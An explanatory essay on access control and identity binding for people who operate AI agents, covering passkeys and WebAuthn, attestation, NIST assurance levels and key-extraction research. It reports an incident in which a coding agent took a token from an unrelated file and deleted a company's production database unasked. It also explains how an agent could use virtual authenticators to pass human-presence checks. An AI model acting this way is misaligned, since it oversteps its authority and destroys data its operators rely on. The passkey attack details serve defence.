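# Access control and identity binding for the people who operate AI systems

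## From a person to an AI action: the links that must hold

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may use a system and what they may do with it. Identity binding is the chain of evidence that links an action on that system to one accountable person. Both predate modern AI, but they have become more pressing as people hand work to agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf. An agent can take *consequential actions*, which are costly or hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, deleting a database or releasing code to customers. An agent's *operator* is the person who directs it, approves its actions or administers it.

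*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities. A court or an employer therefore needs a way to trace an agent's actions to a person or company. The paper describes identity binding as authenticating an identity, then linking it to an agent or its actions. It compares this to a license plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. The name behind an agent need not be public, provided that the right authority can obtain it when necessary.

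*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that nobody can begin to assess whether a person was negligent without knowing which AI acted and which human sent it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability for agents as a reliable path, subject to due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. Monitoring does not supply that path, because an observer can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and "still have no defendant".

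### Four basic concepts

For example, an engineer named Mara uses a coding agent at work. The agent runs on her laptop and can reach the company's live production database, which customers depend on. While cleaning up after a software change, the agent sends the database service a request to delete a table. Four separate matters are relevant to that request.

- **Identification** is the claim about which account is asking. The request carries the username "mara", which anyone could type.
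- **Authentication** is the test of that claim. The service checks that whoever is asking controls a credential registered to Mara's account, such as a password or a private key.
- **Authorization** is the decision about what the account may do. Mara's account might have permission to read the table but not to delete it.
- **Accountability** is the ability to show afterwards who was behind the action and to hold that person to it. A month later, the company can establish that Mara approved the deletion, or that she did not.

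Authentication gives reasonable assurance that today's user is the same one who used the account before, according to *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal systems. A successful login does not establish the user's legal name unless someone checked the name when the account was created.

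The US government's catalog of security controls already requires organizations to identify each user uniquely and to associate that identification with "processes acting on behalf of those users". This text appears in *Identification and Authentication*, a page from FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal agencies. Mara's agent is such a process, but how to meet the requirement for agents is less settled. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), still asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to trace agent actions back to human authorization. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

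### The chain from Mara to the deleted table

Six links connect the engineer to the deletion: person, account, credential, session, agent and action. The database service is the *relying party*, which asks for proof of identity and decides whether to accept it. It has direct evidence of only some of the links.

| Link | What the service can observe | What a reader of its records must infer |
|---|---|---|
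| Person | Nothing directly; at most, the result of an earlier identity check | That a particular real person, Mara, stands behind the account |
| Account | An identifier and its permissions | That Mara alone uses it |
| Credential | A correct password or a valid signature | That Mara supplied it |
| Session | A secret that the service issued at login and now receives with each request | That whoever logged in is still in control |
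| Agent | Often nothing; sometimes a label or token for the software | Which program is acting, and on whose instructions |
| Action | The command, its time and its result | That Mara wanted it and understood it |

The link between person and account can be missing from the start. Chan and colleagues note that some services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user. Even a strong login does not identify the person behind the pseudonym. If a team shares one account, an action can be traced to the team but not to a particular member.

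Someone else may use a person's credential through theft or with that person's consent. Temoshok and colleagues designed their levels of authentication strength against theft, and they state that few technical controls can detect or stop an account holder who willingly gives a secret away. A thief also has many methods, such as a counterfeit login page, a copied key file, or malicious code that operates a security device left plugged into a laptop.

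A *session* is the period after login in which a service accepts requests without a new login. Sessions exist because people will not type a password for every click. In a browser, the usual session secret is a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. The session connects the service to a piece of software, and only indirectly to the person using it. An access token is a secret that lets an application use a service on someone's behalf. Under NIST's guidelines, a relying party must not treat an access token as a sign that the person is present, because the token may remain valid long after they have left. It is normal for a person to be away while an agent works. For example, Mara may start the job and go to lunch.

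The agent itself has several identities, and verifying one does not verify the others. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the model (the trained weights), the agent (a particular configuration of instructions and tools), the workload (the process now running on some machine) and the delegated identity (authority that comes from a person or organization). A service might verify the workload and still not know who sent it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) finds this gap in existing schemes for agent identifiers, which establish that an agent is valid and locatable but do not tie its actions cryptographically to a liable human. Delegation is meant to close this gap by having a person give the agent limited authority in a form that others can trace.

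### One log entry, four explanations

Suppose the service's log has only one line for the event, which records the time and that Mara's account successfully deleted a table. Mara may have typed the command herself. Her agent may have issued it through her open session, with or without her knowledge. A colleague may have used her unlocked laptop or a password she once shared. Or a thief may have copied her session cookie and sent the command from another country.

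All four cases leave the same line in the log, because each time the service received a valid secret for the account and a command that the account had permission to give. Recording the network address might expose the thief, but it would not distinguish between Mara, her agent and the colleague at her desk, because all three share one. If Mara had nothing to do with the deletion, she cannot use the log to show it.

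A real case from April 2026 had the same structure. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records reports that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS kept the database with the hosting company Railway. The agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, and took the token it needed from a file unrelated to that task. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, that Railway's interface authenticated the request and honored it as it would one from a person's command line or an automated script. Railway later recovered the data.

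The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organizations could not clearly separate agent activity from human activity. Agents worked through shared service accounts at 43% of organizations and under human users' identities at 31%. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds, from the same survey, that 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. Organizations could report more than one arrangement. The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, so the percentages are best read as rough. Otsuka and colleagues cite a lower figure, 21.9%, for organizations that treat agents as independent identities.

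### Signatures and tokens

Much of the technology that helps rule out some of these explanations relies on public-key signatures. A program generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and may give the public key to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the owner's device combines it with the private key to compute a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the signature matches both the key and the message, so changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. With a sound algorithm, it is computationally infeasible to work out the private key from the public key or to forge a signature without the private key.

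An eavesdropper who records a signed message can send it again, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent this, login systems have the service send a *challenge*, a fresh random value, for the device to sign. A recorded signature then fails because it was made for an earlier challenge. A passkey, a key pair made for one service, uses this exchange in place of a password.

Signatures also suit accountability better than shared secrets do. When Mara logs in with a password, the service receives the password and could in principle use it to impersonate her. Message authentication codes, which are checksums that two parties compute with one secret key, have the same weakness. Either party could have produced a given code, so it can't settle a dispute between them over who did. A service that holds only Mara's public key can check her signatures but cannot make them. A valid signature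 shows that someone or something used her private key on that exact message. We can only infer that it was Mara, and the strength of that inference depends on how well she and her device protect the key.

Access tokens also come in two kinds: those that work as a secret the holder shows, and those that require the holder to prove control of a key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines the first kind, a *bearer token*, as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The Railway token was a bearer token, so finding it in a file was enough to be able to use it.

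A *key-bound token* works only with proof of a matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way to build it. The software requesting access generates a key pair and, when it requests a token, proves that it holds the private key. The issuing server ties the token to the public key. For each later request, the software signs a new statement that includes the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the token. The receiving server checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

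The protection has limits that matter for agents. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside the legitimate software can use the key without stealing it. An agent on Mara's laptop may be able to do the same, and if the private key sits in a file beside the token, the agent can read both. The signed statement also leaves out the body of the request. In the Railway case, the instruction to delete was in the body, and the web address was a general one used for many kinds of command. A proof of this kind would have shown that the sender held the right key, but it would not have covered the deletion.

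### What identity binding is meant to prevent

Identity binding is meant to prevent four main problems. In *account takeover*, an outsider gains control of Mara's account and acts as her. *Unauthorized commands* can come from an intruder or from her own agent, when it makes a request that goes beyond what she allowed. *Misuse by unvetted people* occurs when someone reaches a restricted capability without passing the required checks. *How to Count AIs* compares tracing agents to the know-your-customer rules in banking and suggests that licensing schemes for agents in medicine, finance or cybersecurity would depend on such tracing. Chan and colleagues add a fourth problem, in which one person poses as many to swamp a system such as an online vote.

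The remaining target is *later denial of responsibility*, as when Mara approves the deletion, regrets it and blames the agent. Security engineers call protection against false denials non-repudiation. The federal control catalog, in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. That standard is too high, because someone can always claim that a thief had the key, and sometimes the claim is true. Good binding makes such a claim harder to assert falsely and easier to support when it is honest.

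Even when all these links hold, an authorized action can be unwise and an agent can behave badly. The PocketOS token was genuine and gave access to everything in the customer's account. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything; according to Abdelwahab, it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. A better login would not have corrected that judgment. Narrower permissions might have kept the agent away from the production volume, and Railway's remedy was a 48-hour delay during which a customer can undo a deletion. Otsuka and colleagues explain more generally that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proving an agent's identity does not guarantee what it will do next.

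## How a passkey login works, step by step

A passkey login strengthens the link between an account and the credential behind it. The standard for it is *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C issued the first version in March 2019 and the second in April 2021, according to the trade site PPC Land. On 25 August 2026 it made the third version, Level 3, a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard. Much of Level 3 confirms what browsers already did; Apple's Safari, for instance, had several of the new features in September 2024. Level 3 remains compatible with the earlier two versions, as former editor Michael Jones notes on the blog self-issued.

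A login involves three parties. The service, or relying party, requests proof. The browser carries the messages and adds facts about the page that made the request. The *authenticator*, a device or software such as a phone, a password manager or a USB security key, holds the private key and signs with it. In the example below, Mara logs in to the console of her company's database service, at console.example.com.

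### Registration

Mara first has to create a passkey for the console.

1. The service sends the browser a random challenge, an identifier for itself, an identifier for Mara's account and a list of the signature algorithms it accepts. The service's own identifier is a domain name, which the standard calls the RP ID (for "relying party"). Here it is example.com.
2. The browser checks that a page at console.example.com may use that RP ID. By default, the RP ID must match the page's domain or be a parent of it, though not one as broad as "com". The browser then writes a short record, the *client data*. This contains the purpose of the request ("webauthn.create"), the challenge and the page's *origin*, meaning its protocol and full domain. The browser computes a 32-byte hash of the record with the SHA-256 algorithm, and sends the hash and the RP ID to the authenticator.
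3. Mara touches the authenticator, or unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. It generates a key pair, stores the private key together with the RP ID, and returns the public key and a credential ID, a label for finding the key later. It may add an attestation, a signed statement about the kind of device that holds the key, which the next section covers.
4. The service checks that the purpose, challenge, origin and RP ID are the ones it expected, and that no account already uses the credential ID. It then stores the credential ID and the public key in Mara's account.

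The service stores only public keys, so an attacker who breaks into it gets no secret that can be used to log in (Trail of Bits, *The cryptography behind passkeys*, 2025).

Registration connects a key to an account, so it is only as trustworthy as the login that preceded it. The standard allows Mara to register a passkey while logged in with an old password. A thief who had that password could also register a key, and every later signature from that key would be valid. Malicious code in the registration page could also substitute an attacker's public key for Mara's. W3C notes that the attacker would then have to tamper with all her later logins too, because her own key would fail.

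If the user has already agreed, Level 3 also lets a site create a passkey in the background after a password login, without requiring a touch. Anyone investigating a disputed action therefore needs to know how and when each passkey was added to the account.

### Login

Logging in follows a similar pattern, using the key that now exists.

1. The service sends a fresh challenge and its RP ID, and states whether it requires a PIN or biometric check. It may also list the credential IDs it will accept. If it does not yet know which account is logging in, it leaves the list empty.
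2. The browser repeats the RP ID check and writes new client data, this time with the purpose "webauthn.get". It sends the hash and the RP ID to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator ignores every key that it created for a different RP ID. It asks Mara to approve the use of a matching key, then signs.
4. The service finds the public key by its credential ID and checks the purpose, challenge, origin, RP ID, flags and signature. If everything passes, it starts a session, usually by setting a cookie.

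The purpose field stops an attacker from passing off a signature made at registration as a login.

### The signed message

The authenticator signs two pieces of data, one directly after the other:

*s* = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The browser, which has access to the page's true address, produces the client data. The authenticator, which can detect a touch or check a fingerprint, produces the authenticator data. It receives only a hash of the client data, so it signs the origin without being able to read it.

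In an ordinary login, the authenticator data is 37 bytes long, which makes the whole signed message 69 bytes. The values in the right-hand column come from W3C's published test data for developers, which uses example.org as the RP ID.

| Bytes | Content | Example, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | SHA-256 hash of the RP ID | bfabc374…52b2e4b5 |
| 33 | Flags | 05 |
| 34–37 | Signature counter | 00000000 |

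The flags byte holds up to eight yes-or-no values, one per bit. MDN's *Authenticator data*, a reference page for web developers, explains what each bit means, except bits 1 and 5, which have no assigned meaning yet.

| Bit | Value | Flag | Meaning when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | User presence (UP) | Someone interacted with the authenticator, for example by touch |
| 2 | 4 | User verification (UV) | The authenticator checked a PIN, a biometric or similar |
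| 3 | 8 | Backup eligibility (BE) | Other devices may receive a copy of the passkey |
| 4 | 16 | Backup state (BS) | A backup exists now |
| 6 | 64 | Attested credential data (AT) | A new public key and its details follow, as happens at registration |
| 7 | 128 | Extension data (ED) | Results from optional features follow |

Two examples show how to read the byte. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number.

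- **0x05** is 5 in decimal and 00000101 in binary, or 4 + 1. The UV and UP bits are 1 and the rest are 0. Someone was present and passed a PIN or biometric check, and the passkey belongs to a single device, with no backup.
- **0x1D** is 29 in decimal and 00011101 in binary, or 16 + 8 + 4 + 1. Presence and verification are the same as before, but both backup bits are also 1. This is a *synced passkey*, which a cloud service or password manager copies between devices.

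The BE bit stays the same for the life of a passkey, while the BS bit can change. A passkey that reports 0x0D is eligible for backup but not yet backed up, so it may later report 0x1D. A passkey that reports 0x05 is not eligible and should never report 0x1D. A BS bit of 1 with a BE bit of 0 is invalid, and the service must reject it.

A service can require, prefer or discourage user verification (UV). The default is "preferred", and under that setting the service accepts a login with a UV bit of 0. If a passkey was registered without user verification, the bit may first be set at a later login. Under the standard, the service must not yet count that PIN or biometric check as an authentication factor, because it has no earlier record of the check. A thief who picked up a security key without a PIN, for example, might have set one. In W3C's example of a synced passkey, the flags are 0x59 at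 registration, without user verification, and 0x1D at the next login, with it.

The service never receives Mara's fingerprint, only the resulting bit. The bit doesn't show that the finger was hers, because several people can enroll fingerprints on one device. A later section covers this problem.

The authenticator sets each flag, so a flag is only as reliable as the authenticator. W3C defines virtual authenticators for testing websites, and a developer can set these programs to grant every request for consent and pass every user verification. If someone had registered a passkey from a virtual authenticator to Mara's account, an agent controlling an automated browser could log in with the flags 0x05 while nobody was there. The service would need attestation, or some other evidence about the device, to distinguish this login from one with a person present.

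### A phishing attempt

Suppose Mara receives an email warning that her database is almost full. The link opens console.example-login.com, an attacker's copy of the console. The attacker's server starts a login at the real console and receives a genuine challenge. On the blog ImperialViolet, WebAuthn contributor Adam Langley describes phishing as this kind of relay, in which the attacker passes a victim's sign-in information to the real site. He describes a remedy in which the signed message includes the site it is meant for.

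The attacker needs Mara's signature on the genuine challenge. The fake page can request one using the RP ID example.com, but the browser rejects the request because example.com is neither the page's real domain nor a parent of it. Some companies need one passkey to work across several domains, so Level 3 lets browsers consult a list of approved sites that the company publishes at its own domain. The attacker's site is not on that list, so the authenticator never receives a request.

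The fake page can instead request a passkey login using its own RP ID, example-login.com. The browser permits this, but Mara has no passkey for that RP ID, so the authenticator returns an error.

The attacker might first persuade Mara to create a passkey for the fake site. Her authenticator would then sign, but the real console would have no record of the new public key. The message would also contain the hash of the wrong RP ID, and the client data would name the wrong origin. Editing the origin would change the hash of the client data and invalidate the signature. The browser and authenticator already restrict where the key works, but W3C requires the service to check the origin as well, in case a faulty authenticator signs for the wrong site.

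This protection works even if Mara does not notice the false address, but it depends on the browser. Trail of Bits describes malware that shows the user one site's name while requesting a signature for another. Many security keys have no screen, so Mara could not see the switch. She would still have to touch the key for each signature, which limits how many the malware could collect.

An attacker who takes over a forgotten subdomain, such as old.example.com, would pass the browser's RP ID check. The console could still reject the login if it accepts only its own exact origin, but not if it accepts every subdomain of example.com.

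### The same attack on other login methods

An attacker can easily relay a password by typing what Mara enters on the fake page into the real one. One-time codes, the short numbers that an authenticator app or text message supplies, expire quickly, but the attacker can relay them too. React SaaS Course's *Passkeys and WebAuthn*, a programming tutorial, explains that a code is just a string, so it still works after passing through the attacker's site. To avoid this, Mara would have to check the address bar herself before typing the code.

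A push prompt appears on the user's phone and asks them to approve a login. When the attacker enters Mara's password at the real console, the console sends a prompt to her phone. She is in the middle of logging in, so she expects the prompt and approves it. Some systems also ask her to enter a number from the login screen, but the fake page can display that number too. W3C warns that any authenticator that works at a distance has a similar weakness, because an attacker elsewhere can trick the user into approving a request even if the authenticator confirms that the user is present.

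| Login method | What Mara does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Types it into the fake page | A password that works until she changes it |
| One-time code | Types it into the fake page | One login, if the relay is quick enough |
| Push prompt | Approves it on her phone | One login, in the attacker's browser |
| Passkey | Tries to sign in and gets an error | No usable signature |

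A passkey does not help if the attacker can steer Mara to a weaker login method. If the console still accepts her password, the fake page can show a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a survey from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, reports 5 billion passkeys in use but finds that passwords remain widespread alongside them. An attacker who cannot use the passkey may also try to replace it through account recovery.

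### Replays and copied keys

A replayed login fails because its client data contain an old challenge. This protection works only if nobody can predict a challenge and the service never accepts one twice. W3C requires services to generate challenges randomly in an environment they trust, such as their own server, and recommends at least 16 bytes, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible values. A challenge should also expire after roughly the time a login may reasonably take, for which the standard recommends a limit of five to ten minutes.

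The signature counter is meant to detect a copied key. An authenticator that has a counter raises it with every signature. The service stores the latest value and treats a new value that is no higher as a warning. Suppose the stored value is 41 and a thief has cloned Mara's security key. The thief logs in with the value 42, and the service accepts it. When Mara next logs in, her key also sends 42, which triggers the warning, but the thief has already been in the account. W3C adds that a malfunction, or messages processed out of order, can trigger the same warning.

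The counter is useless for synced passkeys, because syncing is meant to copy the key and all of Mara's devices would have to agree on one running count. Langley's *Signature counters* (ImperialViolet, 2023) explains that synced passkeys never implement the feature, so their counter stays at zero and the service skips the comparison. Langley sees little value in the counter even for hardware keys. The sites Langley had seen check it treated a mismatch as a temporary error, which lets a thief try again with a higher number, and Langley had never heard of the counter catching an attack.

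### Evidence from use

The evidence that passkeys resist phishing comes mostly from their design and from attempts to break it. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on passkeys and added some of their own. They found that successful attacks take substantial effort and resources, and that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". They also cite an industry count of more than 890,000 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025. The paper examines which attacks are possible but does not measure how often they succeed against accounts with passkeys.

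Before-and-after figures on account takeover are scarce. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) describes a 12-week passkey deployment with 1,200 users, during which no employee lost control of an account. There were 0.6 help-desk tickets per 100 users per week, compared with 12.8 with passwords. With both methods, 98.0% of logins succeeded on the first attempt.

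The field results don't include a takeover count for the password period, so the absence of takeovers in the trial cannot show a decline. The trial was also small for such a rare event. If each account had a 1 in 400 chance of takeover over 12 weeks, we would expect three takeovers among 1,200 users, but about one trial in twenty would still have none. The result is therefore good evidence only against takeover rates above roughly 1% a year, and the rate under passwords may already have been lower than that.

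Industry data measure convenience more than security. In the FIDO Alliance's Passkey Index, companies reported that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods, and that login-related help-desk incidents fell by 81%. About a third of accounts had a passkey, and the people who enrolled may differ from those who did not. In the FIDO Alliance's 2026 survey, a third of consumers reported that they had experienced an account compromise or received a breach notice. A breach notice does not mean that anyone entered the account, so this figure cannot be used as a takeover rate for comparison.

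A better study would follow the same accounts before and after a service removed passwords and codes altogether. It would also have to count takeovers among accounts without passkeys, because attackers can choose easier targets. W3C warns that on some login pages, an attacker can enter a username, see whether the service asks for a passkey or a password, and concentrate on the accounts that still use passwords.

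## What hardware-held keys add, and how a service can tell

Where Mara keeps her private key partly determines how likely it is that a passkey signature came from her. An attacker might copy the key and use it from anywhere, or leave it in place and use it there to produce signatures. Keeping the key in hardware protects well against copying, but less well against unwanted signatures.

### Four places to keep a private key

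| Where the key is | Who could copy it | Who could cause it to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Software store, such as a file or a local password database | Any program that can read and decrypt the store; anyone who finds an exported copy | The same programs and people |
| Synced password manager | Someone who takes over the cloud account or its recovery process; malware on a synced device; possibly the provider, depending on the encryption | All of these, and anyone who can unlock a synced device |
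| Security chip in a computer or phone | Someone with the device, laboratory equipment and a flaw to exploit | Anyone who can unlock the device; malware, if the chip signs without a fresh PIN or biometric |
| Separate security key | Someone with the key, laboratory equipment and a flaw to exploit | Anyone who holds the key and knows its PIN, if it has one; malware on the connected computer, if someone touches the key |

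KeePassXC, a password manager that stores its database on the user's own computer, can export a passkey as an unencrypted file. *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks* (Grafnetter, 2026) describes a tool that loads such a file and logs in as the victim, without the original database or its master password. Bitwarden, which syncs passkeys between devices, can encrypt its exports but doesn't by default.

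A synced passkey's security also depends on the login to the cloud account. If that login uses a password, a criminal who phishes the password and any second factor may obtain a passkey they could not have phished directly. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to its identity guidelines, suggests encrypting the keys with a secret that the provider does not know and requiring a two-factor login before a new device can join. These measures protect the cloud copy, but most of the attacks that Grafnetter knows of target the applications on users' devices.

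Google's design for Chrome on Windows is meant to keep passkeys off the user's computer. An isolated environment on Google's servers decrypts the passkey and signs with it, and Chrome authorizes each request with a separate key that only the computer's security chip can use. *Pass the Passkey*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three attacks on this design, all of which begin with malware on the computer. The malware could obtain a signature without any action by the user, get the user verification flag set without a PIN or biometric, or extract the master key that decrypts all of the user's synced passkeys. Google stopped Chrome from writing the master key to a log, but malware could still find it in Chrome's memory, and Google had no way to replace the key.

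In the same research, the malware could not use the security chip's key on another computer, but it could have the chip sign on the infected one, because Chrome had set up that key to work without a PIN or fingerprint. A separate security key is harder to misuse this way because the computer does not control its touch sensor and Mara can unplug the key.

Even a well-protected key is little help if a service accepts old signatures. Grafnetter found that Windows 11 wrote complete passkey signatures, including those from security keys, to a log that ordinary users could read. Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organizations, did not reject reused signatures. Together, these flaws let an attacker impersonate an administrator without access to the key.

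### How attestation works

Passkeys from all four places produce signatures in the same format, so the console cannot distinguish them at login. Attestation gives the console evidence about the device when Mara registers the passkey.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer installs an attestation private key in each device, along with a certificate that vouches for the matching public key. Devices of the same model often share one attestation key.
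2. When Mara registers, the console asks for attestation. Her security key generates the new passkey and puts its public key into the authenticator data, together with the AAGUID, a 16-byte number that identifies the device's model.
3. The security key signs this data with the attestation key. In the common "packed" format, the signature is *a* = Sign(attestation private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)).
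4. The console verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks that the certificate leads back, through any intermediate certificates, to a root certificate that it trusts. It can find trusted roots in the FIDO Metadata Service, a directory of authenticator models.
5. The console checks that nobody has revoked the certificates and that its own policy allows this model. If the attestation is not trustworthy, W3C recommends rejecting the registration. A service may still accept the passkey, but it then has no cryptographic proof of what kind of device made it.

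A login normally includes no attestation, so the console has to rely on information from registration. If Mara's private key cannot leave the device that created it, a valid signature must have come from that device, and the device's firmware must have set the flags. This reasoning fails if someone can copy the key.

Without a trustworthy attestation signature, the AAGUID proves nothing, because software can copy a real product's AAGUID. Some authenticators offer self attestation, in which the new passkey signs its own registration, but this proves only that the authenticator holds the new private key. W3C says that an authenticator with self attestation or none "provides no guarantees about its operation".

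An intruder in Mara's account could also buy a security key of an approved model and register it, and its attestation would be valid. Grafnetter calls a passkey planted this way a shadow passkey. It keeps working after Mara changes her password. Some company login systems also let administrators register passkeys for other people, which is useful for mailing new employees a ready-to-use key. An attacker with the same permission could plant a passkey in an account with more privileges.

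*Enterprise attestation* identifies an individual device, for example by serial number. If the company records which key it gave to Mara, the console can reject every other key, including those of the same model. This links the passkey to a record of who received the device, although Mara could still lend someone the device and its PIN. To protect privacy, security keys and browsers release this information only to approved domains. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* says that its newer keys can store 16 such domains, up from 2, so a company can cover several login providers and test systems.

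### Can an agent operate a passkey?

WebAuthn requires authenticators to check for a person, but the user presence and user verification flags are only the authenticator's own report of that check. The signature prevents anyone from changing the flags afterwards, but it does not show that they were true when they were set. This weakens the claim, often made in passkey guides, that AI agents cannot use passkeys. *Claude Code, OpenClaw, ChatGPT Agent & Passkeys*, a newsletter issue, calls the answer "a hard no" on the grounds that WebAuthn requires a gesture such as a fingerprint or PIN and no software agent can fake one.

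Software can set these flags itself. Grafnetter's tool sets both to 1 by default. Playwright, a browser automation program, includes a virtual authenticator like those in the previous section. Authsignal, a company that sells passkey software, explains how developers can use this authenticator to register a passkey, sign out and sign back in on a test machine with nobody there.

Whether an agent could log in as Mara without her help depends on the passkey and on the console's checks.

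- **Software passkey, no attestation required.** The agent can log in if it can read the private key. It could also register a virtual authenticator during a session that Mara left open, and use that later.
- **Synced passkey.** An agent running under Mara's account on her computer might obtain a signature as Unit 42's malware did. In the simplest version of that attack, the user verification flag stayed at 0, so GitHub rejected the login. eBay accepted it, because it requested user verification but did not check the flag. It fixed this after Unit 42 reported the problem.
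- **Attested security key.** The agent can request a signature, but someone normally has to touch the key.

When a computer registered a new key for confirming user verification, Google's cloud service did not use attestation to check whether secure hardware had created the key. Malware could therefore register its own key, and the service would set the user verification flag for any request signed with that key.

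A touch doesn't prove that a person is present either. In an experiment at the security company NCC Group, described in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) soldered a small electrical switch to a security key's touch sensor and attached about 30 centimeters of wire. Closing the switch registered as a touch, so a computer could approve requests automatically. An agent could not do this through software alone, because someone first had to modify the key.

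The newsletter's claim is therefore too broad. Software alone should not be able to make an unmodified security key sign without a touch, but a service can rely on this only if attestation has shown that the passkey belongs to such a key.

### NIST's three levels

NIST's Special Publication 800-63B-4, issued in July 2025, turns some of these differences into formal requirements. Its chapter *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels (AALs), which provide "basic", "high" and "very high" confidence that the person logging in controls an authenticator registered to the account.

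| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Recommended; the service must offer it as an option | Required |
| Exportable keys | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Authentication intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |

Authentication intent means the user takes a deliberate step for each login, such as touching a security key. This step makes it harder for malware to use a connected authenticator unnoticed. Federal agencies must require phishing-resistant logins from their staff and contractors, even at AAL2.

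A synced passkey can meet AAL2. Like any passkey, it resists phishing and replayed logins. AAL2 also requires two authentication factors. The device that holds the passkey is one, and the PIN or biometric that unlocks the passkey is the other. If the user verification flag is 0, NIST requires agencies to count the passkey as a single factor, so the user needs a second factor.

AAL3 requires a private key that cannot be exported, held in hardware that isolates it from the rest of the device. A passkey can qualify if it stays in a suitable security chip or security key, but a synced passkey cannot, however strong its encryption, because syncing exports the key. Taking over a cloud account is therefore not enough at AAL3, and an attacker usually has to obtain or control the device.

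The backup eligibility flag is meant to show the console whether a passkey can be synced, but software can set this flag falsely too. NIST recommends that agencies use attestation for their own staff, but for services open to the public it advises against rejecting synced passkeys that lack it. A public service may therefore count a login as AAL2 based on flags it cannot verify.

AAL3 does not prevent malware from using a connected key when someone touches it. NIST also sets stricter session limits at this level, which a later section covers.

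### How researchers copied a security key

A non-exportable key is meant to stay in its hardware, but a design flaw may let an attacker extract it. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described how to extract private keys from the YubiKey 5 Series, a popular line of security keys from Yubico. The flaw was in software that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with the devices' chip.

The attack exploited a property of ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. To create it, the chip picks a secret random number *k*, derives *r* from it and computes

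*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *N* is a public constant. "Mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*, mod *N*. Solving for the private key gives

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Anyone with the message and its signature knows every value on the right except *k*, so a single leaked *k* reveals the private key. The time Infineon's software took to compute *k*⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved, and the differences were visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

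In Roche's scenario, an attacker first steals the victim's password, then takes the security key without the victim noticing. The attacker opens the key's case, measures its emissions for a few minutes while it signs, and returns the key. The measuring equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. Calculating the private key took about 24 hours, and Roche estimated that more engineering could cut this to less than an hour.

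The attack is still difficult in practice. The research took two years, and an earlier attempt to open some YubiKey models had destroyed them. According to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), an attacker also needs the PIN or biometric if a passkey always requires user verification. Kondziela later tried to reproduce the attack in two weeks with a homemade probe and captured the leaking signal, but ran out of time before recovering a key. The published work had clearly made the first stage easier, but the attack was still not routine.

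The flaw also threatened attestation. Yubico warned that an attacker who extracted an attestation key could build a fake YubiKey that passed attestation. Because devices of the same model often share an attestation key, the attacker might only need to buy one in a shop and extract the key from it. A service that trusted that model of security key could not then reliably tell the fake from a real one.

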